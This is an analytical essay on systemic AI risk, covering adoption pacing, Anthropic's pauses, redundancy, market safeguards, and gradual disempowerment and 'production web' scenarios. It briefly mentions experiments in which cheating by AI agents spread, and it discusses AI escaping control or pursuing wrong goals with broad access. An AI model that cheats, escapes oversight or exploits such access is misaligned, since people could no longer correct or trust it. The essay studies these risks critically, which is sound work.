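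But this doesn't make rapid adoption everywhere the best experiment. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans himself recommends running small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, rather than pausing. Systemic harms such as overloaded employers and funds that all sell together appear only when most participants use the tool, so a trial with 1% of firms scattered across a country would probably miss them. It would reveal more to have nearly every firm in one town or small market use the tool and compare the results with similar places that did without. Facebook's staged arrival at American colleges worked a little like this, though nobody planned it as a safety test.

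The two models are closer than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman list learning from early use as a question for later research, and Gans accepts that irreversible adoption calls for caution. Much therefore depends on whether adopters can return to their old methods, which is partly up to them. A firm that keeps its old procedures and some of the staff who know them can reverse a failed experiment, so it has much less reason to wait than a firm that has closed the department.

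### Restriction or resilience?

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose case for slow diffusion appeared in the second section, would rather make society more resilient than restrict the technology. They define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that limits on releasing AI models depend on a single control that is hard to maintain. Rivals and freely downloadable models catch up within months, so a restriction works for a few months at most. Enforcing it for longer would mean controlling what researchers may publish.

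They also worry about leaving defenders without tools. Automatic bug-finders such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks, have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders often got more out of them because they had deeper access to their own systems. They also cite encryption, which the US government tried to restrict because criminals might benefit. The government largely gave up, and online banking now depends on encryption.

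Caution can also discourage useful products before any rule takes effect. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against long bans on releasing models but much weaker against slowing adoption in a particular industry. A supervisor can require a bank to phase in a credit model without controlling who downloads that model, so it doesn't matter whether rivals can copy it. Delaying a release by a few months also has some value. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

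Their own account of why governments neglect resilience is also a problem for their position. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas restricting a few companies may take only an executive order. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference summarise the policy advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". A government could easily promote diffusion and neglect resilience, and hospitals would then depend more on AI without being better prepared for its failure. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the claim that advanced AI will diffuse slowly, and if that is right, there will be less time to build defences.

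### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic tried several kinds of delay in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the company, calls for slowing AI development without stopping it. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve the filters that detect dangerous requests. Amodei says the filters were not yet good enough for more capable models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

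The six weeks in that headline refer to a separate measure. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model from November to January. No security incident prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones.

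Anthropic has at least said what the time is for. Amodei (2026) had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must use any time they gain wisely. The release pause is aimed at misuse, such as AI-assisted hacking. It does nothing for firms that already depend on Anthropic's older models, and it doesn't reduce errors that those models share with others. Customers who want the newest model can also go to a rival, which could leave more of them with the same supplier. It is too early to have measured whether the pause prevented harm.

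The other measures seem to delay AI progress only briefly, at least in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, but considers that estimate slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on the same forecasting model, so they aren't independent. They also concern how fast AI improves, while a firm's exposure to a fault depends more on how fast it adopts existing AI.

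A company that slows down alone may lose customers, as may a firm that refuses to automate while its rivals go ahead. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies describe this pressure and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone down together. The pressure is probably real, though investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic, whose shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement for reasons that are unclear.

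### Staged release

Releasing a product to a few users first is a cheap way to address shared faults. But subtle errors take many cases to detect. Suppose a bank's old model rejects 20% of loan applicants and a faulty update rejects 21%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need about 25,000 applicants for each model. A small lender might never have that many. A supplier could pool results from all its customers, but only if they agreed to share them.

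CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after its 2024 failure, but one company's later record can't show how many outages the change prevented. Staged releases also don't protect against a fault that stays dormant until every stage is complete, and the fault in CrowdStrike's software lay dormant for months.

### Several suppliers

A second supplier helps most when a single company's service stops. Suppose each of two suppliers is down 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each supplier's downtime comes from outages at a cloud provider they share, both are down together for about 44 hours a year.

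Buyers can sometimes discover a shared cloud provider by asking. Other common causes are harder to remove:

- Models from different companies often make the same errors, as measured earlier.
- Different models may all read the same false report.
- The backup may lack room for everyone who switches to it.
- One government's order can cut off several suppliers from the same country.

A firm should therefore choose its second supplier with a particular failure in mind, because a different brand name is not evidence of protection against either outages or errors of judgement. For outages, the firm needs separate data centres and reserved capacity. For errors of judgement, it needs a system that gets different cases wrong from the first, which it can check only by running both on its own past cases.

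Variety in basic design takes longer to create. Gans argues that by the time a dominant type of AI proves harmful, it may have advanced so far that nobody can easily switch to another. His precedent is nuclear power, where military needs shaped early reactor choices more than safety or efficiency did. He suggests public funding for neglected designs before anyone needs them. This could work, but a government would have to support several designs that might never become competitive.

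### A fallback without AI

A fallback without AI protects against more kinds of failure than a second model does, because it doesn't depend on AI suppliers. The best evidence for such a fallback is the recovery from the corn blight, when seed companies could return to pulling tassels by hand. But the fallback has to be large enough. If an AI tool handles 1,000 invoices an hour and the remaining staff can process 200, the firm needs to decide beforehand which fifth to pay first. It also needs to practise the manual procedure, or it may discover during an outage that the procedure relies on software that has failed too.

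People also make shared errors, and dermatologists tended to misjudge the same photographs too. But unlike with AI, a faulty update can't change everyone's judgment overnight.

### Halts and exit fees in markets

Financial regulators already have tools for slowing a run or a crash, whether or not AI started it. Cecchetti and colleagues recommend strengthening circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp fall, because AI could make selling faster. A halt interrupts forced sales and gives people time to check whether the news is true. In the flash crash of 2010, prices began to recover soon after a five-second halt, which is encouraging evidence for this approach.

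Halts can also backfire. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within days, after traders apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. Trading programs would be at least as quick to sell ahead of a halt. In 2010, firms' own automatic pauses left the market short of buyers. One coordinated halt with a known reopening time therefore seems safer than hundreds of firms pausing on their own.

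Exit fees deal more directly with investors' reasons to run. In the investment fund described earlier, raising $1 in cash used up $1.20 of assets, and the investors who stayed bore the loss. With a fee of one-sixth, an investor leaving with a $1 share would receive 83 cents. Raising that much uses up $1 of assets, so the others lose nothing and have no reason to leave first. A thousand models could still sell because of the same false report, but their sales wouldn't give other investors a reason to follow. Cecchetti and colleagues list such fees among the tools that regulators already have.

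Commitments can have a similar effect, as they did when AI depositors formed coalitions in the simulated bank, but those AI systems weren't managing real deposits.

### Incident reports and critical providers

A regulator can detect correlated failures, which no firm can see in its own records, if each incident report names the supplier, the model version and the hour. Reports also speed up learning, and faster learning greatly shortened the best waiting time in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the experiments on cheating AI agents, where warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating, though only in a laboratory and on a single programming problem.

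EU law already requires some of this. The AI Act requires companies that make the most capable models to assess the risks and report serious incidents. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to report major technology failures and plan how they would leave an important supplier. It also lets European supervisors inspect technology companies that they designate as critical to the financial sector.

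These rules work better for outages than for shared errors, because a thousand slightly wrong credit decisions may never look like an incident. Cecchetti and colleagues propose labeling financial products that use AI so that investors know. A label with the model's name would be more useful, because a supervisor could then count how many funds relied on the same model.

Oversight of suppliers has gaps too. Cecchetti and colleagues note that the EU authorities responsible for financial stability can't regulate AI providers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU. They recommend phasing in new rules, since acting too early could hold back useful products and acting too late could leave authorities unable to contain the risk. Hacker and colleagues write that both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlook harm from interactions among AI agents. Because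 the AI Act's duties apply to one model at a time, a supervisor could examine three credit models and find each acceptable without learning that they all reject the same borrowers.

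## Could these effects add up to a catastrophe?

AI's smaller harms could in principle add up to a catastrophe, but nobody has shown that they will. Arguments for this possibility rely on both some well-documented mechanisms and forecasts of how institutions will behave over decades.

A lasting catastrophe would destroy a society's means of recovery. The United States recovered from expensive failures such as the corn blight of 1970 and the stock market crash of 1987 because people still knew how to do the work and institutions could still organise it. The most extreme kind of catastrophe is existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse in what humanity can achieve. The number of deaths doesn't determine whether a catastrophe is permanent. A society might rebuild after a war that killed millions, whereas a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might take power without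 killing anyone.

### Many small harms and one shock

Most writing on existential risk from AI describes one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes a slower route to catastrophe. In its "accumulative" hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until an event triggers a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each greenhouse gas emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

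Whether disruptions accumulate depends on how long repairs take. Suppose serious disruptions occur at random, four a year on average, and each takes six months to repair. On average, two are under repair at any time. If society can cope with nine at once but not ten, the chance that ten or more are under repair at a given moment is about 1 in 20,000. If disruptions become twice as frequent and repairs take twice as long, the average rises to eight and the chance rises to 28%, even though no single disruption has become worse.

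Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake media have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and rival blocs have split the world economy. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into wars while each government is busy with its own crisis.

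The early steps of this argument have the best support. AI already causes local harms, and the Amazon outage and the flash crash showed how a failure can spread within one sector. Kasirzadeh then argues that harm in one sector weakens defences in others, for example because people who distrust all news ignore official advice during a blackout. This is plausible, but she supports it mostly by analogy with power grids, financial markets and the climate. The last step, irreversible collapse, is a forecast, and she acknowledges that researchers still need to model these feedbacks and test the models against historical data.

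The story is also a weak illustration of the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a sufficiently fragile society. But the shock in the story is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The story therefore doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the earlier erosion.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, so a crisis in one region can quickly reach all the others, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread this way, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be irreversible.

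### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that a catastrophe could happen slowly, without a collapse. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Companies need workers, who then spend their wages as customers. Workers' pay has made up around 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70% of it. Even dictators need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders.

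If AI could do this work better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to look after people, and people would have less power to make them do so. For example, a strike would put little pressure on an employer who didn't need the strikers. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Firms might foresee the harm and still be unable to hold back from automating, as in the earlier model of automation and lost demand.

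Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while losing influence. For example, if the economy grew tenfold while workers' share of income fell from 60% to 10%, their total income would still rise by two-thirds. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which capable AI becomes widely used, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford to live.

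| Step | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Some evidence | States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to expand schooling and political rights |
| AI replaces most human work | Forecast | AI has had little measurable effect on total employment so far |
| Competition pushes firms and states to adopt it | Theory and some evidence | Economic models, and present rivalry between AI companies and between states |
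| Institutions that don't need people stop serving them | Analogy | Governments funded by oil |
| Losing influence in one area weakens people in others | Historical examples | Tobacco companies used their wealth to influence both laws and public attitudes |
| The loss becomes permanent | Forecast | No precedent |

The argument relies heavily on an analogy with oil. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that citizens then take less part in politics. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when the state needs its citizens' taxes less. The analogy could also understate the danger, because oil-rich governments still need human police and soldiers, whereas a government with capable enough AI might not.

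The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have so far spread only through people, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, singles this out as a great point.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a smaller kind of disempowerment in everyday use of AI, in which AI distorts a person's view of reality or leads them to judgements that aren't really their own. It describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive, so finding cases in everyday use doesn't show that institutions have stopped needing people. But the two could be connected. If people who work with AI outcompete those who don't, while producing work that fits human values less well, more and more of the economy could drift away from those values.

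### Harm with nobody in charge

A slow catastrophe might have no culprit. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them, and its first category, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harms for which no one in particular is accountable. Suppose a harm occurs if at least 600 of 1,000 firms automate a certain task, and 900 do. The harm would still have happened if any one of those firms had held back, so a court could not find a firm whose decision made the difference.

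In one of Critch and Russell's fictional examples, employers screen applicants with a program that predicts who will be arrested. People it flags can't find work, and some of them turn to theft. The police use the same program, so they investigate more unemployed people, and the resulting arrests seem to confirm the predictions.

Their larger story ends in a threat to human survival. Companies adopt AI managers because they are helpful, and fully automated companies prefer to trade with one another because such trade is faster. Prices fall and living standards rise. Eventually, automated firms in mining, construction, energy, transport and manufacturing form a "production web" that can supply all its own needs. The firms no longer depend on human workers or customers, and they use up farmland, water and even oxygen. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they rely on the web for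 food and can't switch it off without a disaster.

Evidence supports the start of this scenario, in which firms adopt AI because it is useful and because competition pushes them to. The self-sufficient web of companies is a forecast. Critch and Russell argue for the loss of control by analogy. One of their examples is ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up defending the trees.

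Their real-world example is the flash crash of 2010, which briefly wiped out about $1 trillion in share value. It fits only partly, because regulators traced the crash to one investor's order, and people could step in and reverse the damage.

Governments can regulate harm even when it can't be traced to a culprit. Critch and Russell point to lead in food, which can slowly damage many people's mental health even though no diner could detect it in a single meal. Governments test food and require records without waiting to prove which meal harmed whom. Regulators could similarly require every firm that uses AI for a given purpose to test and report, whether or not that firm alone could cause a disaster.

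### Would people let it happen?

In both slow scenarios, people fail to stop the damage over many years. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this implausible. He argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out the conflict and organised opposition that new technologies tend to provoke. People also act on what they expect. Just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it, fear of AI could cause a political backlash long before AI had replaced most workers.

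Jedlička overstates the omission. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the slow route allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss at length whether governments, markets and culture could correct one another. But he is right that neither paper estimates how strong the opposition would be. His own alternative is not reassuring, because he thinks the conflict over AI could be among the technology's most serious consequences.

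Earlier sections describe several organisations that adapted. CrowdStrike began releasing updates in stages, curl stopped paying for bug reports, and Wikipedia banned text written by language models. In each case, the harm was easy to see and one organisation could act on it alone. A gradual loss of influence across a whole society would be harder to notice, and no single organisation could address it alone.

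Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to check another often just moves the problem. If AI takes most jobs, for instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for money, but the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. A follow-up essay, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, adds that each such remedy sounds reasonable on its own, but that all institutions would be coming to rely less on people at the same time.

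The argument gives a good reason to expect failures in different sectors to be related, because it identifies a common cause. It gives a weaker reason to expect failures in one sector to worsen those in others. Suppose that losing 10% of their economic influence causes people to lose 5% of their political influence, which then reduces their economic influence by another 2.5%. Each round is a quarter the size of the last, so the economic loss levels off at about 13%. It would keep growing only if each round were at least as large as the one before. Kulveit and colleagues show that influence can pass from one area to another, but they don't estimate how much.

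People can also stop using a harmful tool, as seed companies did after the corn blight. That depends on keeping the old skills and on not losing out by stopping before others do. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because a country that gave up AI's benefits could fall behind those that didn't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. But a country could keep some protection without giving up AI, for example by paying to keep trained people in essential services, which would cost much less.

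Predictions of a slow catastrophe are hard to refute because a good decade is consistent with them. In one simulation that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do every task, so today's wages can't settle the question. But the theory does make some testable predictions. It would probably be wrong if AI came to do a large part of the economy's work while people's share of income and control over major decisions held steady. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of output and the fraction of big corporate decisions that AI makes. Kasirzadeh also calls for monitoring but leaves the danger levels to later work, so it is harder to say what would count against her hypothesis.

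A narrower version of the argument may be easier to defend because it requires fewer steps. In the LessWrong discussion *gradual disempowerment*, one commenter thinks AI is more likely to concentrate power among a few people than to leave everyone without it. That would still be a lasting catastrophe for most people if the few could never be removed.

### What experts expect

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest international review, treats these arguments cautiously. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and defines systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. This definition is looser than the first section's test because it doesn't require any system to stop working.

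In the new edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues cover only two systemic risks, to jobs and to human autonomy. The previous edition (2025) covered a wider range, but the new one concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so leaving a risk out does not mean they judged it to be small. On jobs, they cite national studies from the United States and Denmark that found no effect on overall employment, alongside signs of weaker demand for young workers in some occupations. On autonomy, they cite a study in which doctors became worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of using AI.

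Gradual disempowerment falls between the categories that Bengio and colleagues use. Their chapter on loss of control covers AI systems that actively escape human control. It mentions passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too much to steer it, mainly in a footnote. Bengio and colleagues say that losses of individual autonomy could build up across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold, but they call this "highly speculative" and note that nobody has a method for measuring it. Hostility to the idea probably doesn't explain the gap, since the writing group included Kasirzadeh and two of Kulveit's co-authors.

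A survey of 272 specialists gives social and economic risks more prominence. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked them to rate 24 risks separately (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The table shows their average estimate of the chance that a risk would cause catastrophic harm within five years, with and without practical, cost-effective ("pragmatic") safeguards.

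| Risk | Type | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | Misuse, loss of control or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | Social and economic | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI with the wrong goals | Loss of control | About 17% | 9% |
| Races between developers or states | Social and economic | 16.6% | 7% |

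The experts rated concentration of power nearly as dangerous as weapons. The difference is too small to rank the two, because the margin of error on the 18% estimate runs from about 12% to 25%. The experts' estimates for inequality and unemployment also stayed above 10% with safeguards in place.

These percentages cover disasters that a society could recover from as well as existential ones. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, about a third of one percent of annual US economic output. They put permanent dictatorship in the same category, so their survey doesn't show how likely the unrecoverable disasters are on their own. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

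Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme events than forecasters with good track records. The survey didn't ask how likely several risks were to combine, which Kasirzadeh's argument depends on. The survey is useful evidence that many specialists take social and economic risks about as seriously as misuse, but weak evidence of how likely a lasting catastrophe is.

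### What more capable agents change

Better AI agents make the second step of gradual disempowerment, the replacement of most human work, more likely. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, but by December agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Bengio and colleagues expect AI to disrupt jobs faster if agents learn to manage long, complex projects within a few years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that consequential use spreads over decades, institutions will have longer to respond. Critch and Russell's production web needs machines that can mine ore, build factories and repair power lines without people, as well as agents that can program.

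Agents also make passive and active loss of control harder to separate. Bengio and colleagues list three features of an agent's environment that affect how much harm it could do: how critical the system is, what the agent can access, and what it has permission to do. A company that hands its payments to agents because they are cheaper increases all three. If one of those agents pursued the wrong goal, it would already have the access it needed, and the company might have nobody left who could take over.

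People could also use agents to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for a person's interests as quickly as automated institutions act. This would work only if the delegates served their users reliably and ordinary people had delegates as good as those of companies and governments.

Agents might also speed up repairs. In the earlier example, if each repair took three months instead of six, disruptions could happen twice as often and the average would stay at two. Faster repair would help less with gradual disempowerment, because people could lose control of the economy while it was working well by the usual measures.
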